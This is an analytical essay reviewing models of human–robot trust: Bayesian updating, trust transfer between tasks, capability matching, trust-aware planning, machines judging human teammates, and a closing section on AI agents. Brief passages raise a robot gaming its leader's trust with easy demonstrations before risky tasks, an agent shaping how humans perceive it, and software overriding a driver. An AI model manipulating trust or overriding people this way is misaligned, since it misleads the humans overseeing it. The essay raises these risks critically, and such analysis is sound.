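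Part of that difference arises even when successes and failures have equal weight. With counts of 9 and 3, one more success raises trust from 0.75 to 0.77, while one more failure lowers it to 0.69. The failure has three times the effect because the robot's good record makes a failure more surprising. A stronger reaction to a trusted machine's mistake is therefore not necessarily unfair.

Unequal weights do have a lasting effect. If the robot succeeds with probability *r*, predicted trust settles at

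*rw*ˢ/(*rw*ˢ + (1 − *r*)*w*ᶠ)

Guo and Yang illustrate their model with weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With these weights, a person's trust in a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would settle at 16/26, or about 0.62. If we read trust as a probability, the person will undertrust the robot forever. The model may still predict the person's reports of trust well, but a machine that used the same weights to choose its partners would make poor decisions.

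The data came from 39 people who each did 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. They steered four drones with a joystick and searched the drones' pictures for threats, but could see the display for only one of these tasks at a time. The drones' automatic threat detector was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time. After each trial, participants rated their trust.

To predict one person's trust ratings, Guo and Yang learned typical starting values and weights from the other 38 participants. They then adjusted these to fit the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The root mean square error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. In those models, each success or failure has the same effect however much experience a person has, whereas most participants' trust changed a lot at first and then steadied.

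The comparison was not quite fair to the older models, because Guo and Yang modified them to use only the machine's performance. OPTIMo, which had the largest error, normally also uses people's interventions. Guo and Yang did not report the error from simply repeating a person's last rating, which might be hard to beat once that person's trust has steadied. Their own model's error rose from 0.059 to 0.085 when the gap between ratings grew from 2 trials to 25.

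Some people did not fit the pattern. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model, "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people reported almost no trust throughout. Because participants differed in these ways, an average across them would not describe any of the groups.

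This experiment cannot show whether trust carries over, because everyone did the same task throughout and the model assumes that the machine's reliability is constant. *TIP* (2023) extends Beta updating to teams with several people and robots. A person can also update her trust in a robot by comparing it with a teammate's trust in that robot. The model assumes that people report their trust honestly, and it still has only one trust value for each pair.

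### Watching a robot do something else

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether trust carries over from one task to another. They recruited 32 people, mostly in their twenties, for two parallel experiments. In one, a real robot with an arm picked up household objects and moved around a room. In the other, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a simulated self-driving car that parked or navigated junctions and roundabouts.

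In each experiment, participants first sorted 12 tasks into two categories, such as picking things up and moving around, and divided each category into easy and difficult tasks. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they trusted the robot to do three of the tasks. After watching it succeed at both or fail at both of two other tasks from a single group, they rated the three tasks again.

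Trust carried over, but mostly to similar tasks. After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot to do the task they had watched differed by 0.28 points on average from their trust in it to do another task in the same category, and by 1.78 points for a task in the other category. Watching the robot also changed people's trust in it for tasks in the other category, but by less. One participant trusted the robot to pick up a can of chips because the can was shaped like the bottle the robot had already handled.

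After people had watched the car succeed, their trust also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. Their trust in the car differed by 1.25 points between the task they had watched and an easier one, compared with 2.43 points for a harder one. Soh and colleagues report the same pattern for the household robot, but the averages in their text show the opposite, 2.0 points for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones. They probably swapped the two numbers. After failures, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks, but this result was not statistically significant.

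Participants also filled in Muir's questionnaire, which measures trust in the robot as a whole. Their scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in the robot on tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust on tasks from another category. The scores therefore accounted for nearly 90 per cent of the variance in trust on the most similar tasks and about 25 to 36 per cent on those from another category.

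This is the most direct evidence so far on whether trust is one attitude or many judgements, and it fits neither extreme. The general score predicted trust better for some tasks than for others, which should not happen if trust is a single attitude. But watching the robot navigate changed some people's trust in it to pick up a lemon, so the judgements are not entirely separate either. The result also suggests that people answer a general question about a robot partly by thinking of what they last saw it do. A survey that asks about general trust straight after a demonstration may therefore unintentionally measure situational trust.

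Each person in the experiment saw only two demonstrations and had nothing to lose if the robot failed, so it is debatable whether the ratings measured trust as Lee and See define it. Sorting the tasks into categories beforehand may also have led people to treat the categories as important. Soh and colleagues say that later work also found carry-over when people could take over from the robot or had money at stake.

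### Trust as a function over tasks

Soh and colleagues then built models that predict trust for any task someone can describe. In these models, trust is a function that gives each task its own value between 0 and 1. Tasks are like points on a map, with similar ones close together. When the robot succeeds at one task, trust rises most for that task and less for tasks farther away.

The Gaussian process version, which is based on probability theory, gives two tasks at a distance *d* on this map a similarity of exp(−*d*²). Tasks in the same place have a similarity of 1 and share evidence fully. The similarity falls to 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at 1 and 0.02 at 2, where a failure at one task is almost no evidence about the other. The model learns the map from people's ratings and the words that describe each task.

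Success at a task raises trust more for easier tasks than for harder ones. Similarity alone cannot explain this, because the distance between two tasks is the same in both directions. Soh and colleagues therefore added imaginary past experiences to represent what people believe before they see the robot act. People start with more trust in the robot on easy tasks and need more evidence to trust it with hard ones. Of two other models, one used a neural network to learn the whole updating process from the data, and the other kept the probabilistic rule but used a network to correct it.

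They tested the models on people whose ratings they had left out, and separately on tasks they had left out. The table gives the average size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Trust never changes | One value that changes | Task similarity | Similarity and prior beliefs | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, household | 0.249 | 0.182 | 0.175 | 0.161 | 0.158 |
| New people, driving | 0.266 | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.176 | 0.172 |
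| New task, household | 0.273 | 0.195 | 0.174 | 0.164 | 0.156 |
| New task, driving | 0.284 | 0.222 | 0.207 | 0.186 | 0.163 |

The hybrid's errors are 13 to 27 per cent smaller than those of the model with one changing value, and the reduction is larger for tasks that were not in its training data. Its predictions are still far from exact, since an error of 0.16 is about one point on the seven-point scale.

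Carry-over explains less of the gain than one might expect. For new people in the driving experiment, sharing evidence between similar tasks reduced the error only after Soh and colleagues added prior beliefs. A single trust value seems to have done badly there mainly because people begin with different amounts of trust in different tasks. The standard errors are around 0.01, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

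The map is also based on the wording of tasks, so its predictions can be wrong when a task sounds like one the robot can do but requires very different abilities. After the robot had steered around obstacles and failed to pick up a lemon, one trained model predicted trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", which both seem plausible. But it also predicted 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", because the wording resembles that of tasks the robot can do and the model does not account for what the trip requires.

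### Matching capabilities to tasks

*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks by the capabilities they require and the proficiency needed in each. Trust depends on how well the trustor believes the trustee's capabilities meet those requirements. A robot's good record in corridors therefore doesn't increase trust in it for a trip to the moon, which requires a rocket.

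A simplified version with one capability shows how evidence carries over. Suppose the leader thinks the most her robot can lift is somewhere between 20 and 60 kg, with every value in between equally likely. Three-quarters of that range is above 30 kg, so her trust that it can lift a 30 kg beam is 0.75. She then watches it try to lift 40 kg:

| What she has seen | Trust to lift 30 kg | Trust to lift 50 kg |
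|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| It lifted 40 kg | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| It failed to lift 40 kg | 0.50 | 0.00 |

If it succeeds, she is certain that it can handle the lighter beam but still unsure about the heavier one. If it fails, she concludes that it can't handle the heavier beam but remains unsure about the lighter one. Soh and colleagues found this pattern for success and suspected it for failure. Here it follows from what the tasks have in common. A more realistic version would allow for accidents, so that one dropped beam would not rule out every heavier one.

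Most jobs need several capabilities. Carrying a casualty through smoke, for example, requires strength and sight. If the leader's trust in the robot is 0.75 for strength and 0.4 for sight, and the two are independent, her trust in it for the whole job is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. If the robot fails, she has to work out which capability was missing before she knows which other jobs she should worry about. The same is true in Mayer and colleagues' account of trust between people.

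The approach works only if someone can list the relevant capabilities and rank the tasks by difficulty. People tend to judge difficulty by what is hard for them, which may not match what is hard for the machine. For example, a robot arm that lifts 40 kg may be unable to hold a wet glass, although anyone who can lift that weight could hold the glass. The model is called bi-directional because a robot can use the same calculation to estimate a person's capabilities.

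### Following a robot after it has failed

In the Georgia Tech evacuation experiment that Robinette and colleagues published in 2016, volunteers followed a robot in an emergency even though it had just guided them badly. If trust carries over between similar tasks, the robot's earlier failure should have made them hesitate.

The participants may have judged the robot separately on finding a meeting room and leading an evacuation, seeing them as different tasks. The name "Emergency Guide Robot" may have encouraged this, since it suggests the robot was built for emergencies. Separate judgments would also explain why people began to question the robot only after it made obvious errors during the emergency. But the tasks were similar in many ways. The same robot led the same people around the same building a few minutes apart, and Soh's participants would probably have put both tasks in the "moving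 around" category.

Several other explanations do not require any trust to have survived:

- Volunteers may have treated the robot as an authority, as the researchers suggest, and obeyed it without judging how reliable it was.
- Some may have guessed that a university would not put them in danger. If they thought they had nothing to lose, almost any level of trust would have been enough.
- With smoke in the hallway, they may have had no time to compare the robot's exit with the doorway they had come in through.
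- Those who heard from an experimenter that the robot had broken down may have assumed that someone had since repaired it.

The maze experiments by Wagner and colleagues make such explanations more credible, because participants said they had lost trust in a robot guide and then tended to follow it again. The evacuation study is therefore strong evidence that people may rely on a robot after it has failed, but only weak evidence about whether their distrust carried over. An experimenter could test this by asking volunteers, just before the alarm, how much they trust the robot to find a room and how much they trust it to lead an evacuation. The experimenter could also show a second group an ordinary sign pointing to the same exit, instead of the robot. If as many people followed the sign as followed the robot, the robot's record would have had little effect on whether people followed it.

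### Trust from a picture of how the machine works

People can also change how much they trust a robot without seeing it do anything. A leader who reads that her robot has an infrared camera may trust it more in smoke. *A Mental Model Based Theory of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2023) explains this by deriving trust from what the person thinks the machine is like.

They borrow the idea of a contract from Jacovi and Miller. The person has a standard for the task, such as making coffee at no more than a certain cost in effort. She also has several possible descriptions of the robot in mind, which Zahedi and colleagues call models, and thinks some more likely than others. The probability that the robot will meet her standard is

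*P*(contract) = Σ *P*(contract | model) × *P*(model)

where the sum covers every model she considers possible. Her trust rises with this probability.

In an example from Zahedi and colleagues, the coffee is on a high shelf. The supervisor considers four possibilities equally likely: the robot can reach the coffee, cannot get coffee at all, has a device for reaching high places, or has to fetch coffee from another office. Suppose the robot's chances of meeting the standard in these cases are 0.9, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, which are invented numbers. Then *P*(contract) is their average, 1.2/4, or 0.30.

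Trust is appropriate if this probability equals the real one. Suppose the robot has the reaching device, so the real probability is 0.2 and the supervisor slightly overtrusts it. Someone then tells her, truthfully, that the robot can get coffee and that there is none in the other office. Only the first and third models remain, and her estimate rises to (0.9 + 0.2)/2, or 0.55. Her trust is now less accurate, even though she knows more about the robot. An explanation that corrects some of a user's mistakes can therefore make overtrust worse if it leaves the most important mistake in place.

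On this theory, trust carries over between two tasks when both depend on the same unknown fact about the machine. If the supervisor learns that the robot has a reaching device, she should trust it more to fetch a file from a high shelf, but not to carry a hot drink down the corridor. A history of successes is useful because it rules out some descriptions of the robot.

Zahedi and colleagues tested part of the theory online with 42 people. Participants read about a robot with a task, such as entering a room, and several possible settings, only one of which would let it succeed. They answered five questions about competence, predictability, reliability, faith and overall trust. They then received information that ruled out some of the settings, and answered again. For half of them, the settings ruled out included the one where the robot could succeed.

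In the good-news group, 20 of 21 people raised their total score, and in the bad-news group, 17 of 21 lowered theirs. Yet Zahedi and colleagues found that the fall in the average total score was not statistically significant, while the fall in perceived competence was. The competence question was about the given task, and they conclude that questionnaires should ask about specific tasks instead of the robot in general.

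That conclusion is reasonable, but the test behind it seems too weak. The reported statistics suggest that the test treated the before and after scores as if they came from different people, which hides consistent changes within each person. If people were as likely to lower their scores as not, 17 or more out of 21 would do so only about four times in a thousand. The total score probably did fall, but it includes the competence question, so the fall does not show that bad news about one job reduced trust in the robot as a whole.

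Predictability changed little in either group. This makes sense for the group given bad news, because a robot that is certain to fail is easy to predict. But it is a problem for any questionnaire that adds predictability to the trust score, because people can find someone predictable without trusting them, as Mayer and colleagues' example of the boss who always punishes bad news suggests.

### Planning around a person's trust

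A robot that can estimate its partner's trust can take it into account when choosing what to do. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), by Min Chen and colleagues, describes a planner that does this. The planner treats trust as something the robot cannot observe directly and must infer. It evaluates each action by how much it will help with the task and how it will affect the person's trust, which determines whether she later lets the robot act or takes over from it. According to Soh and colleagues, plans that took trust into account led to better outcomes.

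The planner used a single trust value for all tasks. To see why that matters, suppose the leader's trust in the robot has counts of 6 and 4, which gives 0.6, and she will let it clear rubble only at 0.7. The robot could first map some easy corridors to show what it can do. How many it needs depends on how much of the evidence she carries over to rubble:

| Weight she gives mapping as evidence about rubble | Successful maps before she lets it clear rubble |
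|---|---|
| Full | 4 |
| Half | 7 |
| None | It never earns her permission this way |

If a robot's planner assumes that trust carries over fully from mapping to clearing rubble, the robot would map four corridors and its human teammate would still block its way to the rubble. If she gives mapping no weight, that time is wasted, and the robot would do better to clear a small pile while she watches. Soh and colleagues have begun to put their multi-task trust model into a planner for this reason.

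A robot that chooses its actions to gain trust can be dangerous. It might do easy jobs in front of the leader until she lets it attempt one it is likely to fail. If its planner gave enough weight to the harm from such a failure, the robot would instead have reason to lower her trust, for instance by showing her early that it cannot see through smoke. It would need to estimate both her trust and its own ability at each task to tell whether she trusts it too much or too little.

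### From robots to AI assistants

All these experiments used robots, drones or simulated vehicles, and trust may carry over differently with other technology. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, notes that much of the early research used industrial process control. Consumer products tend not to need constant monitoring, and their failures rarely lead to injury or job loss. People who watch a product less closely gather less evidence about how it performs each task, so they may rely more on their general impression of it.

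*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of people's trust in robots and of robots' own estimates of trust. For AI assistants that write software, *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) draws attention to Lee and See's idea of specificity. A programmer's overall rating of an assistant does not show how specific her trust is. She might accept its unit tests without reading them but check every line of its security code, or she might no longer check either.

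Soh and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt to programming assistants. Programmers could rate their trust in an assistant at several jobs, watch it succeed or fail at one, and rate the others again. The experimenter would also need to measure how well the assistant does each job. People who see it write a good sorting function may then trust it more to fix a security fault, which is a mistake unless assistants that are good at one are usually good at the other.

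## How should a machine decide when to trust its human teammates?

A robot searching a damaged building needs people for jobs it cannot do, such as fitting a neck brace on a casualty. In her doctoral thesis, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) imagines a small robot that finds a survivor in rubble and has to choose which teammate to ask for help. It could compare how strong its teammates are, how fast they can carry someone and how motivated they are to go to that spot. The thesis comes out of several years of work on artificial trust at Delft University of Technology, most of it with Myrthe Tielman and Catholijn Jonker.

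### From behaviour to a decision

*Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2023) sets out steps for a machine to decide when to trust a human teammate. The machine observes a person's manifesta, which are behaviours it can detect, such as how quickly she finishes a job. From these it infers her krypta, the hidden qualities that make her more or less trustworthy, such as skill. It then forms the kinds of belief that Castelfranchi and Falcone described, about her competence (whether she can do the task) and her willingness (whether she will do it in this context, regardless of her ability). The machine predicts what she will do, makes a decision and updates its beliefs when it sees the result.

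Suppose the rescue robot finds a casualty who needs a neck brace. It has seen its leader fit 18 braces, 17 of them correctly, but she is directing three crews by radio and answered only 3 of its last 8 requests within a minute. A less experienced colleague fitted 7 of 8 braces correctly and answered all 8 requests. If the robot starts from an even prior and counts successes and failures, it gets these (invented) estimates:

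| | Competence | Willingness | Chance of a well-fitted brace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Colleague | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The robot's choice should depend on how bad each kind of failure is, as well as on who is more likely to fit the brace well. Suppose that, compared with waiting for the medical team, a well-fitted brace is worth 10, an unanswered request −2 and a badly fitted brace −20. Asking the colleague is then worth 3.4 on average and asking the leader 1.6. If the robot's sensors suggest a spinal injury, a badly fitted brace might be worth −40. Asking the colleague is then worth −0.2 and asking the leader 0.8, so the robot should ask the leader, even though she is half as likely to end up fitting the brace well. The robot could not work this out from the last column of the table alone.

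The machine could also take some work off her. If it watched a camera feed for her and her willingness rose to 0.80, asking her would be worth 3.6. Centeio Jorge and colleagues allow for this by adding a dependence belief, about how much one party needs the other, which a machine can use to recognise that a person needs help.

If she does not answer, the robot should lower its estimate of her willingness to 4/11, or 0.36, and leave its estimate of her competence at 0.90. "Willingness" is a misleading word here, because she would gladly come if she were free. The robot should record that she was busy. Otherwise it will still rate her willingness as low in a quiet week, when she could answer every request.

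### When a machine's trust is appropriate

Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, define trust as a belief about trustworthiness. For an artificial agent *a* and a human *h*,

*T*(*a*, *h*) = *B*ₐ(*TW*ₕ(*a*))

Here *TW*ₕ(*a*) is how trustworthy the human actually is towards this agent, and *B*ₐ marks what the agent believes. The human's trustworthiness has the agent in brackets because she may follow one robot's instructions and ignore another's. The agent's trust is appropriate if its belief is correct:

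*B*ₐ(*TW*ₕ(*a*)) = *TW*ₕ(*a*)

The human's trust in the agent is appropriate under the same condition with the roles reversed, and their mutual trust is appropriate when both conditions hold. *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2024) adds the task and the team configuration to the formula.

The agent also needs a belief about the human's belief, *B*ₐ(*B*ₕ(*TW*ₐ(*h*))), because she is unlikely to follow its instructions if she does not trust it. The 2021 paper sets this nested belief equal to her actual trust and to the agent's actual trustworthiness, but treating the three as separate quantities is more useful. Suppose the robot has a 55 per cent chance of carrying a casualty safely through smoke, and the leader thinks the chance is 80 per cent. If the robot estimates her trust at 0.80, its nested belief is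 correct but her trust is too high, so it should warn her.

The paper's test for overtrust and undertrust seems mistaken. It compares the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness with its belief about the human's, so a strong robot with a weak human teammate would count as overtrusting the teammate. The 2024 chapter instead compares the human's belief about the agent's trustworthiness with the agent's belief about its own. This is a sensible way to detect when the human overtrusts the agent, but the chapter still labels the result as the agent's trust in the human.

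Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest an agent that knows its own trustworthiness could correct a person's trust by changing how trustworthy it is "or simply how it lets the human perceive it". For example, an agent that seems unintelligent might start to justify its instructions. This helps if the instructions are good, but a convincing justification for bad instructions produces overtrust.

Their main example is a car that either a person or software can drive. Normally the person drives and follows the software's instructions, and the software takes over when it detects danger. A machine that overrides someone it distrusts may have misjudged her ability or its own. Suppose the software correctly gives the driver a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a collision and estimates its own chance at 97 per cent. If snow on the sensors has reduced its real chance to 80 per cent, taking over doubles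 the risk of a collision, even though its trust in the driver was appropriate. An override rule therefore needs accurate estimates of how well both the person and the machine would perform in the same conditions.

The 2021 paper estimates a person's trustworthiness as a weighted sum of her ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model. The overloaded leader would score highly on all three and still not answer. The formula includes the environment, which could cover her workload, but the paper does not specify how workload changes the scores. It also treats integrity as similarity between the human's and the agent's values, so a robot programmed to put speed before safety would give a careful leader a low integrity score.

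### Watching people in a simulated supermarket

Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, proposed predicting competence and willingness from the same three qualities plus the person's strategy (how they weigh benefits against drawbacks). Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, then looked for behaviour that would reveal these qualities. They had 54 people spend ten minutes collecting products in a two-dimensional online supermarket.

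Two simple software agents, X and Z, each requested a product. The participant chose one agent to help, searched the aisles for its product and brought it back. She could also give up, or lie by pressing "Collected" without the product. A delivery earned 10 points for her and 10 for the team. A lie also earned her 10 points but deducted 5 from the team, and giving up deducted 5 from both her and the team.

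To make people's behaviour vary, the researchers let one group see every product from anywhere in the shop. They asked another group to imagine that Agent X was a friend, and a third to imagine that their pay depended on their personal score. The rest had no special instructions. Afterwards, participants rated their own ability, benevolence and integrity. The table compares these ratings with the software's cues:

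| Quality | Cue | Correlation with self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Time per completed task | −0.2 |
| Ability | Moves per task, adjusted for difficulty | 0.0 |
| Ability | Moves per unit of time | 0.2 |
| Benevolence | Share of completed tasks that were for Agent X | 0.3 |
| Integrity | Not lying | 0.1 |
| Integrity | Not giving up | 0.0 |
| Integrity | Lying equally often to both agents | 0.2 |
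| Integrity | Giving up equally often on both agents | 0.0 |

These correlations are weak, and even the strongest could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Participants' overall self-ratings correlated more strongly, at 0.5, with the share of Agent X's requests that they completed.

Some cues correlated much more strongly with success, largely because of how the researchers defined them. Favouring Agent X correlated at 0.8 with completing X's requests. Suppose a participant makes 20 choices, picks X 12 times and completes everything. X's share of her completed tasks is 12/20. X also makes about 20 requests, because it asks for something new whenever she chooses Z, so she completes about 12/20 of its requests too. Centeio Jorge and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this result from the definitions.

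Very few people lied or gave up, so the study could hardly test the integrity cues. A machine that trusted everyone to finish what they had accepted would have been right almost every time. The 2023 paper's baselines for judging models of artificial trust include machines that always trust, never trust, or trust at random. Because there is no direct measure of human trustworthiness, models can be judged by comparing the outcomes of their decisions with those of the baselines.

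The researchers concluded that strategy explained behaviour better than benevolence or integrity. Of the 50 people they asked about their goals, 39 said they had tried to collect as many products as possible and 34 to collect them quickly. About half chose products that looked easy or were close by, and only two said they had set out to help Agent X in particular. But a strategy of earning points for little effort cannot fully explain their behaviour. A lie earned as many personal points as a delivery and took almost no work, yet few people lied, even though 16 said they were trying to maximise their personal score. Participants may have been honest, or may have behaved well because they were on a call with the experimenter.

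The study also shows how a machine can misjudge people from thin cues:

- The server responded more slowly to participants who were farther away, which could make them look less able.
- The group that could see every product averaged 51 seconds per task, compared with 71 for the group with no special instructions. The difference is uncertain, but a better view can clearly make someone look more skilled.
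- The researchers counted giving up as a lack of commitment, though they accept that it can also show a lack of ability.

Ability, benevolence and integrity may still describe people well, but a machine that has watched someone for ten minutes can observe only part of their ability and very little of their benevolence or integrity. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suspect that these three qualities are not the best krypta for such a team. They had no independent measure of how trustworthy anyone was, so they could not tell whether the cues or the self-ratings were at fault. Appropriate trust is hard to verify for the same reason, since its definition compares a belief about someone's trustworthiness with their actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly.

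### Asking people instead of watching them

In her thesis, Centeio Jorge concludes that the relevant qualities in a human teammate depend on the task. If success depends only on being somewhere on time, punctuality may be all that matters. She also suggests that a machine ask people directly about their competence and willingness. In one of her later studies, people wanted artificial teammates to consider their preferences only when the work was not critical. In urgent or high-stakes work, they cared most about efficiency.

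That finding is about preferences, so willingness can still matter in an emergency. A robot may reasonably ignore the leader's dislike of fitting neck braces, but it has to predict whether she will come.

A direct question also reduces the need for surveillance. Researchers have tried to measure trust from brain activity, heart rate, sweating and eye movements. Centeio Jorge and colleagues write in their 2024 chapter that such measurements, at least of the brain and heart, do not suit realistic teamwork. A leader's fast pulse could come from fear or from climbing stairs. An employer could also use the records to decide whom to promote or dismiss, which gives people a reason to behave insincerely around the machine. A question such as "Can you come now?" is less intrusive, although it takes some of an overloaded leader's limited attention.

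The thesis warns that a machine with the power to distrust people could harm them or undermine their autonomy. For example, a robot might stop asking someone for help after a few early failures. It would then get no new evidence about her, so her low score would become permanent. The robot could avoid this by occasionally asking her to do a job where failure would do little harm.

### From pairs to teams

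A team of five has 20 trust relations, because each member may trust each of the other four to a different degree. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) draws on a 2021 account of "distributed dynamic team trust" by Huang, Cooke and colleagues. That account traces personal and technical influences on trust over time, across a network that can include commanders and other people outside the immediate team.

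Webb and Hunt distinguish trust in one agent (component-level trust) from trust in the whole team (system-level trust), and neither determines the other. Suppose a rescue needs a robot to map the route, the leader to clear it and a colleague to carry the casualty. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the team's chance is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. A commander who requires at least an 80 per cent chance could therefore trust every member but not the team. But two robots that each have a 70 per cent chance of finding a survivor have a 91 per cent chance between them, if their failures are independent.

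In Webb and Hunt's proposal, each robot keeps two models. The "trust-out" model estimates how far it can trust the others, and the "trust-in" model estimates how far they trust it, which is again a nested belief. If trust-in falls, which the robot might infer from the leader overriding it more often, it could explain itself. If trust-out falls, it might monitor a teammate more closely. Closer monitoring will uncover more of the teammate's mistakes, so the robot must count her successes just as carefully to keep the monitoring itself from lowering her score.

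Robots can also learn from the network. If A trusts B and B trusts C, A may take this as evidence that C is trustworthy. Webb and Hunt suggest feeding such estimates back into each agent's own model, but this risks counting the same evidence several times. Suppose the robot has counts of 9 for success and 1 for failure for the leader, so its trust in her is 0.90. After it sees her fail once, its trust falls to 9/11, or 0.82. It tells a medic and a commander, who each report the failure back. If it treats their reports as two more failures, its trust falls to 9/13, or 0.69, after a single mistake. To avoid this, the robot needs to know where each report came from.

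Measures of the network can mislead in other ways. Webb and Hunt give the example of a five-member team whose communication counts as "sparse" if members are in contact with fewer than 1.5 others on average, which means at most three of the ten possible pairs are talking. An experienced crew may not need to talk much, so a robot that takes this as a sign of poor cohesion could be wrong.

### Trust in a team that has just formed

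After a disaster, people and robots may have to work together without ever having met. To start work, they can trust one another provisionally, which organisational researchers call swift trust. According to Webb and Hunt, swift trust draws on the surroundings, each person's tendency to trust, superficial cues and imported information, such as a certificate or the reputation of the fire service that supplied the robot. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that swift trust suits short-lived teams, while trust based on ability, benevolence and integrity may suit teams that last. Their 2021 paper borrows a formula for benevolence that requires at least two past interactions, so a robot could not use it for a stranger.

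A robot can represent imported information as imaginary past experience. Suppose it gives a certified medic starting counts of 8 successes and 2 failures, and a volunteer counts of 2 and 2. Its starting trust values are then 0.80 for the medic and 0.50 for the volunteer, who needs six successes in a row to catch up with a medic the robot has never seen at work. This is reasonable if certificates predict performance at the task. If the robot based its starting counts on age or accent, it would be stereotyping, and it might never give the volunteer the six tasks needed to correct the stereotype.

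Even when the robot's estimate of a teammate's trustworthiness is low, it still has to consider the alternatives. As the 2024 chapter points out, refusing to trust can be riskier. A robot might ask an unproven volunteer to carry a casualty out of a burning room rather than wait for the medic.

### Trust that is good enough

Webb and Hunt argue that a team should aim for "satisficing" trust, where each member's trust needs to reach only the threshold for the current task. That threshold may rise during a mission, for example when civilians enter a building that was empty.

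Suppose the leader's trust in the robot to carry a casualty is 0.65 and her threshold is 0.75. The robot could first show her that it can lift a test weight, which may raise her trust. Or she could steer its arm herself, which may lower the trust she needs to 0.60. Webb and Hunt call the second approach variable autonomy, because the robot's independence varies with the situation. They also include "trust dampening", such as a timely warning that a job may be beyond the robot's capabilities. Dampening matters because trust can be sufficient without being appropriate. If the leader's trust is 0.80 but the robot's real chance of success is 0.60, she should not send it, even though her trust is above the 0.75 threshold.

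To manage trust during a mission, a robot has to measure it without interrupting people with questionnaires. In Webb and Hunt's experiment, 22 participants each worked with two robots in an area of about 200 square metres while a tracking system recorded everyone's movements. In one condition, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. Participants reported their trust before and after the mission, and the change correlated with how closely their movements synchronised with those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that damaged trust made people coordinate less well. The correlation also fits other explanations, for example that people who coordinated well with a robot came to trust it more. Webb and Hunt's wider framework is still an outline, and they have not shown that a team using it performs better.

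They leave value judgements to people. If a robot must choose between watching a target building and helping to evacuate a civilian, it should pass the decision to a human teammate. Before the mission, the team would agree when the robot must hand back control and who is responsible for what it does. This limits the risk that a machine overrides people it distrusts, but it works only if somebody is free to decide. The overloaded leader answers only 40 per cent of requests within a minute, so the team must also agree whom the robot should ask next and what it should do if nobody replies.

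## Do the models hold for AI agents that can take almost any action?

The rescue leader could list her robot's possible actions: mapping a corridor, clearing rubble or carrying a casualty. Suppose that after the rescue she asks an AI agent to write the incident report from the crew's files and email it to the hospital. The agent uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to choose each step and carry it out with tools such as a web browser, an email account and a command line. She can list the tools, but not everything the agent could do with them. Most formal models of trust require a list of possible actions, because they assign a trust value, a payoff or a probability to each one.

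### Why the list runs out

An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of five steps can follow 100,000 different sequences of tools, and each step can also involve a different file or address. A command line alone lets an agent run almost any program on the computer.

Even a complete list of single steps would not be enough, because the leader cannot work out her trust in a sequence from her trust in its parts. She may trust the agent to read the casualty list and to email the crew, but not to email the list to the crew, because that would disclose medical records. Conversely, deleting a draft is risky on its own but harmless once the agent has saved a copy. A trusted action set for an agent would therefore have to contain whole sequences or describe their effects.

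The context is also less stable than it was for the robot. The robot's context changed when smoke came into the corridor from outside, but an agent changes its own context as it works. Its emails can reveal a patient's name only after it has opened the casualty list. If the leader judged "send an email" to be safe at the start, her judgement may be out of date by the twelfth step.

Her evidence may also be less useful. People in Soh and colleagues' experiments carried trust over between similar tasks, which is sensible only if a machine that does well at one task also does well at similar ones. An agent that summarises nine witness statements faithfully may invent a detail in the tenth. There is little direct evidence on how uneven agents' skills are, partly because common tests do not measure it. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering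 Agents* that SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix faults in real software, shows whether an agent resolved an issue once, but not whether three attempts would produce the same fix.

### What twenty students would delegate

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science undergraduates to use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can send messages, change files and run commands. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. Each did five tasks in the same order, with made-up documents and a test email account. After each task they answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average answers to three of them:

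| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

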